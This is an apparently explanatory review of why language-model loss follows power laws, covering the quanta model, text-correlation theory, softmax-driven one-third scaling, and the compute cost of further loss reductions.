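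Word frequencies follow a power law known as Zipf's law. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one. Hutter tested this on the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the different words appeared only once, and a power law fit the learning curve for classifying words reasonably well. At larger sample sizes, the error fell faster than the power law because the text contains a finite number of words.

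However, Zipf's law corresponds to an a of about 0, for which the formula gives an exponent of zero, so word counts alone can't explain an exponent near 0.3. The patterns that matter would have to be something other than single words, with frequencies that fall more steeply. Hutter also calls the model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning. For one thing, its learner never generalises from one pattern to a similar one.

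Novikov obtains the same formula for any learner, whether a person, a group or a neural network, if skill is defined as the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation. The shape of the learning curve then depends mainly on the environment rather than the learner. The error falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, and as a power law if their frequencies follow a power law.

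### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a similar model with skills in place of memorised patterns. They call these skills quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or ability, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. The model assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. It also assumes that the kth most used skill is used with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)).

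If learning a skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples, rather than the one in Hutter's model, the data exponent is still a/(1+a) and only the coefficient changes. If every skill also uses the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, so the model-size exponent is a.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. A separate part of the input indicated which task applied, and the task frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly, which shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth power law.

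The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the model predicts an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but the loss fell with an exponent of 0.45. Training time scaled as task frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so rare tasks took less extra time than expected. This alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The list of tasks also ends at 500, which makes the loss fall faster once few tasks are left to learn and may explain some of the remaining gap.

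The evidence for language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient of the loss on each. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict them. In many groups, the tokens shared a recognisable skill, such as increasing a number in a sequence by one. Group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.24, whereas the model-size exponent of 0.083 they measured on the Pythia models implies −1.083.

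The team estimated the uncertainty of the measured slope at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. But the test is loose, because a slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 is consistent with data exponents from about 0.04 to 0.31, a range that includes most of the values other studies have measured for language. The same grouping method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on the bit-counting tasks, where the true slope was −1.4. The expected slope is uncertain too, because the exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit without a loss floor. Adding a floor roughly doubled the exponent in Barkeshli and colleagues' Pythia fit, and doubling it here would move the expected slope to about −1.16.

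On some tokens the loss drops suddenly at one model size, but on most it improves across several sizes. Most tokens therefore don't seem to depend on a single skill that the model either has or lacks, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that they draw on many skills at once. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, since they trained only one model of each size. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

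The model also predicts that β equals α/(1 + α). Havrilla and Liao's theory of data dimension implies the same relation, so confirming it would not favor one theory over the other. Michaud and colleagues pointed out that the original Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to this relation than to α = β. The corrected exponents, however, are much closer to α = β.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper's "domino" model predicts that the two exponents are equal, which seems closer to published results. But both models predict a model-size exponent of zero when a is 0, which contradicts measurements.

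None of this explains why skill frequencies would follow a power law. Brill derives one from percolation theory, the study of how randomly linked points form clusters. Each cluster of inputs that call for the same behaviour is one skill. At the critical density of links, where one giant cluster begins to form, cluster sizes follow a power law. In six or more dimensions, the k-th largest cluster is proportional in size to 1/k², so a is 1. The derivation therefore gives the square-root rate, unless the skills are hard to learn.

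### Correlations that fade with distance

Cagnetta and colleagues work with two statistics of the text, so they do not need to identify skills. Their theory applies when the amount of data is the only bottleneck.

One statistic measures how strongly tokens depend on each other at a given distance. Take two tokens, such as "Lily" and "her", and count how often the second appears exactly n places after the first. Then subtract the frequency one would expect if the two were unrelated. Doing this for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary produces a large table of differences. Its largest singular value, a standard measure of the strongest pattern in a table, fades with distance as

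n^(−c)

A finite corpus gives only a noisy estimate of this table. Each entry comes from averaging over about D pairs of tokens, so its error is of order 1/√D, just as for the coin. A model can't make use of dependence at distance n until the signal stands out from this noise, which requires n^(−c) to exceed roughly 1/√D. The greatest usable distance, or prediction horizon, is therefore

n* = D^(1/(2c))

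up to a constant factor. With c = 0.88, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much data.

The other statistic is the uncertainty about the next token. It falls as the reader takes more of the preceding text into account, and the theory assumes that it approaches its limit as

n^(−g)

where n is now the length of the context. This is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis, which the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed in 1990 after re-examining Shannon's data on the predictability of English. The limit is the entropy rate, the uncertainty that remains however much of the preceding text one knows.

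A model that makes full use of the text within its horizon, and no use of anything beyond it, has an excess loss proportional to (n*)^(−g). Inserting the formula for the horizon gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−g/(2c))

The derivation assumes that a model learns to use the text within its horizon faster than the horizon grows. If the loss from using that text imperfectly falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and g/(2c). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this assumption on contexts of up to 12 tokens. At every length, a transformer's loss approached its limit faster than D^(−g/(2c)).

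### Why the total is slower than its parts

The predicted exponent is 1/2 multiplied by g/c. The 1/2 comes from the square-root rate at which each correlation becomes detectable as data grows. If g equaled c, the total loss would fall at that same rate. But Cagnetta and colleagues found that g is only about a third of c, so the predicted loss falls more slowly.

With a hundred times as much data, the noise in each estimated correlation falls to a tenth, as classical theory predicts, so a model can detect correlations ten times weaker. Based on the values for TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, these correlations lie about 14 times as far back in the text. Extending the context by that factor removes only 57% of the excess loss, whereas the square-root rate would remove 90%. The loss falls more slowly than the noise because further progress depends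 on ever weaker correlations, which contribute less and less to prediction.

In Hutter's model, too, the exponent is the rate at which the remaining benefit shrinks divided by the rate at which the data requirement grows. Encountering a pattern of frequency p takes about 1/p examples, while distinguishing a correlation of strength s from noise takes about 1/s² examples. The classical results describe how fast one learns a fixed quantity, but in both models there are always more quantities to learn.

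### Testing the prediction

Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on slices of two text datasets, TinyStories and WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Most were GPT-2-style models with about 98 million parameters. They also trained LLaMA-style models on TinyStories and GPT-2-style models with up to 600 million parameters on WikiText, to check that model size was not limiting performance. They tuned the training settings separately for different amounts of data.

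Counting pairs of tokens is enough to measure c, but counting can't give g because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The team therefore estimated g from the losses of their best-trained models at each context length, which are upper limits on the true uncertainty. Different model designs gave similar curves, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. This suggests that g is a property of the text, although measuring it still requires a trained language model. Cagnetta and colleagues note that Takahira and colleagues got a somewhat lower value, 0.23, by compressing mostly news articles.

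| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Fading of correlations, c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Fall in uncertainty, g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent, g/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, five smallest amounts of data (95% interval) | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured exponent, largest set of points (95% interval) | 0.149–0.175 (12 points) | 0.147–0.161 (8 points) |

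The measured exponents agree well with the predictions, especially for small amounts of data, and the theory has no adjustable constants. With these exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and about 137 times as much on WikiText.

Both exponents are far below the 0.3 to 0.4 found in most fits to large language models. One reason may be that the training runs went over the same text many times, usually 8 to 20. Repeated data also gave low exponents in other experiments.

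The theory also predicts how the curves of loss against amount of data are related across context lengths n. The unscaled curves are well apart because longer contexts need more data before they become useful, but multiplying each loss by n^g and dividing the amount of data by n^(2c) should make them all coincide. The rescaled curves matched closely on both collections of text, and the match became visibly worse when the team moved c outside its margin of error. This is better evidence than a single matching slope because the same two numbers, g and c, have to line up many curves at once.

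The LLaMA-style models on TinyStories were an exception, as their curves lined up best with a c between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A value of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but the models' overall loss was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### Short horizons and an unsubtracted floor

The theory predicts how fast the loss approaches the entropy rate, so a test of it should subtract the entropy rate from the loss. For their main fits, however, Cagnetta and colleagues drew straight lines through the total loss on log-log axes to get both g and the measured data exponent. They also used the total loss to line up the curves. They estimated and subtracted a limit only in their check on short contexts.

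Leaving out a positive loss floor makes both g and the measured data exponent too low, but doesn't affect c, because correlations fade towards zero. If the irreducible share of the loss is similar in both fits, the two exponents shrink by about the same factor, so the prediction still appears to succeed. For example, if half of the loss on TinyStories were irreducible, the true g would be about 0.65 and the true data exponent about 0.37. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence for the link between the exponents than for their absolute values.

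An omitted floor could also explain why the measured exponent on TinyStories drifts downwards as the fit includes more data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a slowdown because the prediction horizon eventually reaches the end of the model's context window. Their data don't show which effect matters more.

Even with the most data, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens, so the experiments tested dependence across a few sentences. Commercial models, by contrast, train on trillions of tokens and can have context windows of more than 100,000. If the WikiText value of c held throughout, a corpus 100,000 times larger would extend the horizon about 460-fold, to more than 10,000 tokens. That extrapolation is risky because the correlations in WikiText already depart from a single power law beyond about 32 tokens. The WikiText estimates are also fragile, since g comes from just three context lengths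 and c has a 17% margin of error.

More fundamentally, a model may be able to use distant text without first detecting correlations between pairs of tokens. Michaud and colleagues' bit-counting tasks show that this kind of learning is possible in principle. Networks learned to tell whether three random bits contain an odd number of ones, even though no single bit is correlated with the answer. Cagnetta and colleagues mention a similar case, in which convolutional networks learned artificial hierarchical data faster than the theory suggests. Whether natural text offers such shortcuts is unknown.

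A power-law loss also doesn't require power laws in the text, as Barkeshli and colleagues showed with random walks. The difference between TinyStories and WikiText is stronger evidence that text matters. In fits to the five smallest amounts of data, the interval for the TinyStories exponent lies entirely above the one for WikiText. This counts against the claim that training imposes the same exponent whatever the data, unless the gap arises only because a larger share of the WikiText loss is irreducible.

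## Does the training procedure slow learning?

Training can produce a slow power law even when the data contain none. In 2026 two research groups derived an exponent of 1/3 from the way networks turn scores into probabilities, which fits the range of 0.3 to 0.4 found in most recent fits to large language models. Showing that this mechanism slows real language models is harder, because in a single pass over fresh text the number of training steps grows with the amount of data.

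### How softmax produces an exponent of 1/3

The last layer of a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score y_i, its probability is

e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j)

Only the differences between tokens' scores affect their probabilities. A token whose score is 2 higher than another's is about 7 times as likely, and one whose score is 5 higher is about 150 times as likely. To predict a token with near certainty, a network therefore has to score it well above the others. Training usually starts from small weights, which give similar scores, so these differences have to grow during training.

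Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, worked out how fast the overall scale of the scores, u, grows. Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly. If the best token scores g higher than the runner-up when u is 1, it scores ug higher at scale u. When the text always continues with the best token, and all tokens except these two have negligible probability, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−ug)). With g = 1, the loss drops from 0.0067 nats at u = 5 to 0.00005 at u = 10, so a modest increase in scale would remove almost all of the remaining loss.

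Near-ties prevent this. In some contexts the top two tokens are almost level, as "dog" and "cat" might be after "my favorite pet is a". With a gap of 0.01, raising u from 5 to 10 lowers the loss only from 0.67 to 0.64. Roughly speaking, the network has not yet settled the contexts whose gap is smaller than 1/u. If gaps close to zero occur at some steady density, the share of unsettled contexts is proportional to 1/u, and so is the average loss:

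loss ≈ c/u

The slope of this curve is c/u² in size. Gradient descent changes u at a speed proportional to the slope, so, leaving out constant factors,

du/dt = 1/u², which gives u ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. Doubling u halves the loss but takes eight times as long, because the slope of the loss shrinks with the square of u. The one-layer version of this problem is convex, but it still converges more slowly than the square-root rate because halving the loss requires a solution twice as far away, and the classical guarantee assumes that distance is fixed.

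### When the rate holds

The exponent of 1/3 applies only within a window. The scale u must be large enough for the network to have settled most contexts. For n tokens with independent, normally distributed scores, that means a standard deviation well above √(2 ln n). But u must also be well below u*, the scale of the target probabilities. Rearranging Liu and colleagues' approximation gives a loss of

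(c/u) × (1 − u/u*)²

The loss is still 81% of c/u at a tenth of the target scale but only 25% at half the target scale, and it falls exponentially near the target.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory by training a one-layer student network, with 32 inputs and 128 possible outputs, to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher with the same design. The student's loss fell roughly exponentially when the teacher's probabilities were nearly even, but as a power law with an exponent of about 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. In the peaked case, u grew with an exponent of 0.38 at the best learning rate. The result did not hold at very high learning rates, because noise kept the student from aligning with the teacher.

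The team then gave the inputs, or the teacher's weights, a power-law spectrum of the kind that sets the exponent in kernel theories, but the student's exponent stayed at about 1/3. When they removed softmax and trained the scores directly on squared error, the loss fell exponentially if all input directions varied equally, and as a power law if their variances followed a steep enough power law. So in this small model, softmax stops the structure of the data from setting the exponent.

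Two further results extend and complicate the theory. The training loss of a small network trained on handwritten digits fell with an exponent of 0.35, although the network saw the same 60,000 images at every step. With weight decay, a common technique that pulls the weights towards zero, a student's loss fell with an exponent of 1/3 while u hardly grew, a case the derivation above does not cover. Liu and colleagues think the weights were slowly rotating towards the right directions and that the slopes shrink in a similar way, but they have no proof.

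*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) derives the same exponent for a one-layer network with a single correct answer for each input. The derivation includes the noise from training on random examples. At a constant learning rate, this noise keeps the network's boundaries between answers slightly tilted, so the share of wrong answers also falls with an exponent of 1/3.

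In this model, shrinking the learning rate as t^(−γ), where t now counts steps and γ is between 0 and 1, raises the exponent for wrong answers to (2 + γ)/6 and lowers the exponent for the loss to (1 − γ)/3. With γ = 0.5, they are 0.42 and 0.17. Smaller updates reduce the noise, which brings the error rate closer to square-root behaviour, but they also slow the growth of u.

### Evidence from language models

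Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in saved checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured each checkpoint's loss on two million tokens of web text and fitted a power law plus a constant to the later checkpoints of each model. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. When they subtracted each model's fitted constant, the four loss curves nearly coincided, and the curves matched more closely when plotted against the summed learning rate than against the number of steps. Three models from the open OLMo family, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, gave similar exponents.

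These fits are weaker evidence than they look. Each estimates three constants from about a dozen checkpoints of a single run, so an error in the estimated floor could shift the exponent considerably. Most of the checkpoints also come from the middle of a learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues warned can make a training curve look too steep.

The window is also narrow. To show that language is peaked enough, Liu and colleagues took Chinchilla's fitted floor of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. For entropy that low, normally distributed scores would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87. The lower edge of the window is about 4.55 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the true figure is close to 6.87, there is hardly any room for a scale well above 4.55 and well below 6.87. In the Pythia models, the spread of the output scores at first grew with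 an exponent close to 1/3 but then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling at the same rate.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) therefore moved the bottleneck to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a transformer's current prediction. Attention also uses softmax, and it often has to pick out a few tokens from a long context. In a toy model with one softmax in the middle and another at the end, the loss fell with an exponent of 1/3 whenever either softmax had to become sharply peaked. This happens because the share of unsettled cases is still proportional to 1/u, and almost any reasonable measure of error shrinks along with that share.

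The largest Pythia model fits this account better than it fits the original one. Many attention heads in its later layers concentrate strongly on a few tokens. Late in training, the scores in some heads were still growing with an exponent near 1/3, although the output scores were not.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the output scores of an existing model of the same size, using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output scores levelled off, but scores in some attention heads kept growing, and the end of the loss curve still fitted an exponent of 1/3. The output softmax therefore can't be the only bottleneck. The evidence that softmax in attention slows learning is circumstantial, since it rests on growth in selected heads. A more direct test would be to remove softmax from attention and check whether the exponent rises.

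### Width, depth and the exponent for model size

Liu and Gore combined the result for training time with two others about the shape of the network. Their formula is

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where m is the width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and ℓ is the depth, the number of layers.

The width term comes from interference between features. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions that stand for different features overlap. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and the interference shrinks at the same rate. The depth term seems to arise because many layers make similar small corrections, which average out each other's errors. If those errors are independent, the squared error from combining ℓ layers falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers were instead following a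 smooth process in small steps, the term would fall as 1/ℓ³, but Liu and Gore say the evidence favours 1/ℓ.

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the width and depth terms, each with an exponent of 1, give a model-size exponent of 1/3. The formula therefore predicts the same value for α and β, though for unrelated reasons.

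Liu and Gore fitted this formula to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. When they let the exponents vary, they got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data. For Farseer, a separate set of 404 training runs in which width and depth always grew together, the exponents were 0.30 ± 0.01 for model size and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data.

The data exponents agree well with 1/3. The Farseer exponent for model size is about three standard errors too low, although standard errors from such fits usually understate the uncertainty. Liu and Gore left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss. They argued that the formula does not apply to undertrained models and chose the cut-offs that made the fitted constants most precise. These fits show that 1/3 is plausible but don't test the mechanism, since any theory that predicts exponents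 near 1/3 would match them equally well.

### Steps or distinct text?

Liu and Gore conclude from the theory that pretraining may be limited more by the number of optimisation steps than by the amount of distinct text. On this view, loss falls slowly because the gradient keeps shrinking, and more data lowers the loss only because it means more steps in a single pass. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, training on it again should therefore help about as much as training on new text. They argue for this but do not test it on repeated data.

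The Pythia results don't show whether loss fell because the models took more steps or because they saw more text, since the two increased together. Plotting loss against the summed learning rate accounts for step size but doesn't separate steps from data. The digit experiment did separate them, but only for the training loss, which can keep falling after the loss on new examples has stopped. In experiments that repeated text many times, the amount of distinct text still limited the loss on new text, so the claim cannot hold for an unlimited number of passes.

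### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues controlled the data by training two-layer transformers on random walks over networks of linked points. These walks contain no power law in how often each point appears, how likely each move is, or how long past positions influence the walk. Learning still followed a power law, which fitted far better than an exponential curve, but the exponent was lower than the 1 that counting achieves.

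The team then moved from random walks towards real language in stages. The simplest artificial language chose each token using only the one before it, with probabilities taken from pairs of neighbouring tokens in web pages. The next two languages consisted of text generated by transformers with one and two layers, trained on the same pages. The team then trained a new two-layer transformer on each language.

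| Training sequences | Estimated entropy, nats per token | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 1,000 points | – | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Random walk, 8,192 points | – | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Random walk, 8,192 points, unequal links | – | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Language of token pairs | 5.40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
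| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

On the random walks, the gap between an exponent of 1 and one of about 0.7 must come from the transformer or its training, because a learner that simply counted the same data would reach 1. The cause is less clear for the language of token pairs, because many of its 33 million pairs are rare, and even a counting learner would improve more slowly than 1/D until it had seen most of them.

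The data exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.41 across the four versions of language as the text becomes more realistic. Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as relatively stable at about 0.5, while the model-size exponent halves. The standard deviations are between 0.05 and 0.09, so the differences between neighbouring versions could be noise, but the overall decline fits the idea that richer text is slower to learn. The fitted exponents also depended on which part of each curve they used.

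None of these exponents is 1/3, so training a transformer with softmax does not always produce that rate. Equal links could explain part of the mismatch. The one-third derivation relies on a gradual range from clear cases to near-ties, but in a walk with equal links, all permitted moves are equally likely and the rest are impossible. However, making the links unequal barely changed the exponent. If attention is the real bottleneck, it would also matter that a random walk makes little use of attention, since the next move depends only on the current point.

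### When gains on some tokens cancel losses on others

Another line of research looks at how the loss on individual tokens changes during training. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that progress slows abruptly after about 5,000 steps. On log-log axes, the loss curve looks like two straight lines that meet at a bend. After the bend, the slope was 0.013 for the smallest model, 0.035 for the largest, and 0.053 for an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. These slopes describe the total loss, which includes the floor, so they are apparent exponents and the floor may explain much of their flatness.

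To explain the bend, the team tracked the loss on each token. An update that helps the model predict some tokens can make it worse at predicting others, and the team measured this conflict as the share of the total change that cancels out. Suppose the loss falls by a total of 150 units on some tokens and rises by a total of 50 on others. The net gain is 100 out of 200 units of change, so half has cancelled. If the totals are 105 and 95, the net gain is only 10, and 95% has cancelled.

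Cancellation rose from about 50% to 95% around the bend, enough to cut net progress tenfold, while the average size of the changes shrank by a factor of only 1.5. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and trace it to gradients that point in opposite directions for different tokens. Larger models had less cancellation after the bend, perhaps because they have more parameters that different tokens can share without conflict.

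Gradient cancellation may be more a symptom of the slowdown than its cause. The gradients of individual tokens cancel exactly at any minimum of the average loss, so cancellation has to increase as a model approaches one, whether quickly or slowly. It would also increase whether the slowdown comes from near-ties, where raising the probability of "dog" lowers that of "cat", or from rare patterns, if learning them disturbs what the model knows about common ones.

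### Telling the two explanations apart

The training-based and data-based explanations make different predictions about three changes that a researcher could make.

| Change | If the data set the exponent | If softmax training sets it |
|---|---|---|
| A different corpus | The exponent changes with the statistics of the text | Only the coefficient changes, provided the targets are still sharply peaked |
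| A different loss function | The exponent can change, for example if the loss raises errors to a higher power | The exponent stays the same if some softmax still has to become sharply peaked |
| More passes over the same text | Gains end once the model has learned what that text can teach | Gains continue with the number of steps, provided the text is varied enough |

Comparisons between datasets give some support to both. When Cagnetta and colleagues tested their text-statistics theory, children's stories and encyclopedia articles had different exponents, although the difference may be due to not subtracting a floor. Fits that included a floor gave exponents of 0.06 for particle jets and 0.57 for gene activity, which are much too far apart for one value to cover all data.

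The corpus alone does not determine the exponent either. Barkeshli and colleagues' small models had a data exponent of 0.51, while Ludziejewski and colleagues' larger models had one of 0.20 on the same web pages. Large language models' exponents cluster around 1/3, as the training account predicts, but these models learned from broadly similar mixtures of text, which could also explain the clustering.

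Changing the loss function has distinguished between the explanations only in toy models, where removing softmax made the power law depend on the data. The 160-million-parameter model trained with squared error kept an exponent of 1/3. That result fits the attention account, but the data-based theories would also predict little change, because the text was equally hard to learn and both losses rise with the square of small errors.

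The sharpest test would vary the number of passes by changing how much of the text is distinct, while holding the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate fixed. If steps are the limit, the final loss should hardly change until the text becomes very repetitive. The low exponents from heavily repeated data favour the data-based explanation at that extreme, but they don't show which limit matters in a single pass.

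### How both could be right

Liu and Gore suggest that the two explanations apply at different stages of training. Early on, a model's probabilities are still fairly even, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the exponent becomes 1/3. They use this to reconcile the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 predicted from text statistics with the higher ones measured in large models.

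That order is difficult to get if both processes contribute to the loss throughout training, because the slower one eventually dominates and the curve becomes shallower. Suppose that each contributes 0.5 nats at first, and that one contribution falls with an exponent of 0.15 and the other with an exponent of 1/3. After a thousandfold increase in data, the first process still contributes 0.18 nats and the second only 0.05.

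Kühn and colleagues worked out a model in which rare tasks and the training procedure can both slow learning. It has many separate tasks, each learned with an exponent of 1/3, and the k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). The total error falls with the smaller of two exponents, 1/3 and the a/(1 + a) from Hutter's model of rare patterns. These are equal at a = 0.5, so rare tasks limit the rate when a is below 0.5, and training limits it when a is above 0.5.

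If the network instead has room for only the most common tasks, the tasks it leaves out set a floor on the error, and the error approaches that floor with an exponent of 1/3 however the task frequencies are distributed. The data exponent fitted at a single model size would therefore reflect training, while the structure of the data would affect how quickly the floor falls as models grow. In Barkeshli and colleagues' simplified languages, the model-size exponent changes a lot and the data exponent changes little, which roughly matches this pattern, although the data exponents are closer to 1/2 than to 1/3.

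## What does the next improvement cost in compute?

Low exponents, whatever their cause, mean that developers need much more compute for each improvement. If Besiroglu and colleagues' fit to the Chinchilla runs is right, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times as much. Both figures follow from the exponents for model size and data, assuming developers split each compute budget optimally between the two.

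### Combining the two exponents

A fixed compute budget C forces a trade-off, because C is about 6ND. A model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The model-size term A/N^α then falls by about α%, and the data term B/D^β rises by about β%. At the best split these two changes cancel, which means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If the budget grows until both terms have halved, this equation still holds, so the new split is the best one for the new budget. Halving the model-size term takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute grows with the product of the two, by a factor of

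2^(1/α + 1/β)

If the reducible loss falls as 1/C^κ, halving it takes 2^(1/κ) times the compute. So 1/κ equals 1/α + 1/β, or

κ = αβ/(α + β)

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate exponents of 0.348 for model size (α) and 0.366 for data (β). Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 49 times the compute, which corresponds to a compute exponent (κ) of 0.178. The compute exponent is always smaller than either α or β because the extra compute goes to both a larger model and more data.

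| Exponents for model size and data | κ | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it | Compute needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.5 | 68% | 4 times | 100 times |
| Both 1/2 | 0.25 | 44% | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.348 and 0.366 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.178 | 34% | 49 times | 400,000 times |
| Both 1/3 (Liu and Gore) | 0.167 | 32% | 64 times | 1 million times |
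| 0.339 and 0.285 (original Chinchilla fit, unrounded) | 0.155 | 30% | 88 times | 2.9 million times |
| 0.18 and 0.20 (Ludziejewski and colleagues, dense models) | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times | 36 billion times |

Costs would rise steeply even if both exponents reached 1/2. Suppose a training run costs $10 million and the price per operation stays the same. At square-root rates, a run that halved the reducible loss would cost $160 million, a run that halved it twice would cost $2.6 billion, and a run that halved it three times would cost $41 billion. With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, the three runs would cost about $490 million, $24 billion and $1.2 trillion, so the third would cost about 28 times as much as at square-root rates.

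Liu and Gore tested their predicted exponent of 1/6 directly. They grouped the Chinchilla runs by similar compute, fitted a curve of loss against model size within each group, and took the lowest point of each curve. These points followed the predicted curve well, and so did those from the Farseer runs. This doesn't rule out an exponent of 0.178, however, because the two predictions are close. After a thousandfold increase in compute, 32% of the reducible loss remains with an exponent of 1/6 and 29% with 0.178, and a slightly different loss floor could hide that gap.

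### What each tenfold step achieves

The table below applies Besiroglu and colleagues' full formula,

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

to five budgets, with the best split between model size and data at each.

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.57 trillion | 0.215 | 2.032 | – |
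| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10^25 | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 0.042 | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Every row is an extrapolation beyond the runs used for the fit. The largest models in those runs had about 16 billion parameters and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens, so no run can have used more than about 5 × 10^22 operations.

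The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is also uncertain. At budgets of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, and the table's best estimate is about 16. If that estimate is right, a developer who used 4 would have about 3% more reducible loss and would need about 19% more compute to make up for it. A developer who used 40 would need about 8% more compute. At this scale an extra 19% is a lot of money, but it is small next to the tenfold steps in the table.

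### Constant proportional returns, falling absolute returns

Each tenfold step in the table removes 34% of the remaining reducible loss. In that sense, the returns to compute do not diminish. If developers multiplied their compute budgets by a constant factor each year, the reducible loss would shrink by a constant percentage.

The absolute gains shrink from 0.072 nats in the first step to 0.021 in the last, or from 3.6% of the total loss to 1.1%. Each step also takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before, rising from 9 × 10^23 operations in the first to 9 × 10^26 in the last. An operation in the last step therefore lowers the loss by only about 1/3,400 as much as one in the first. In general, the gain from one more operation is proportional to 1/C^(1+κ). With these exponents, it falls by a factor of 15 whenever total compute grows tenfold.

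A developer who wants to lower its model's loss by 0.05 nats needs about 4 times the compute when starting from 10^23 operations. It needs 11 times the compute from 10^24, 68 times from 10^25 and nearly 8,000 times from 10^26. From 10^27, no amount of compute is enough, because only 0.042 nats of reducible loss remain.

People can therefore look at the same curve and describe the returns to compute as either steady or collapsing. Which description is more useful depends on whether a small drop in loss near the floor is as valuable as a larger drop further from it. The compute requirements also assume a fixed training method, and better methods can lower them.

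### Does the curve stay straight?

The three-term formula implies that the best model size is an exact power of compute, which gives a straight line on log-log axes. The Chinchilla team saw signs of a bend when, in an appendix, they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and final third of the points with the lowest loss for their compute. The three lines led to different projections. The team did not model the bend but noted that it suggests even smaller models may be best at large budgets.

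A plot of total loss should bend somewhat, because the curve flattens as it nears the floor E. But E adds the same amount however compute is split between model size and data, so it can't affect which model size is best. If the best model size does grow more slowly at large budgets, the exponents change with scale, and a single value of κ is only an average over the range of the runs.

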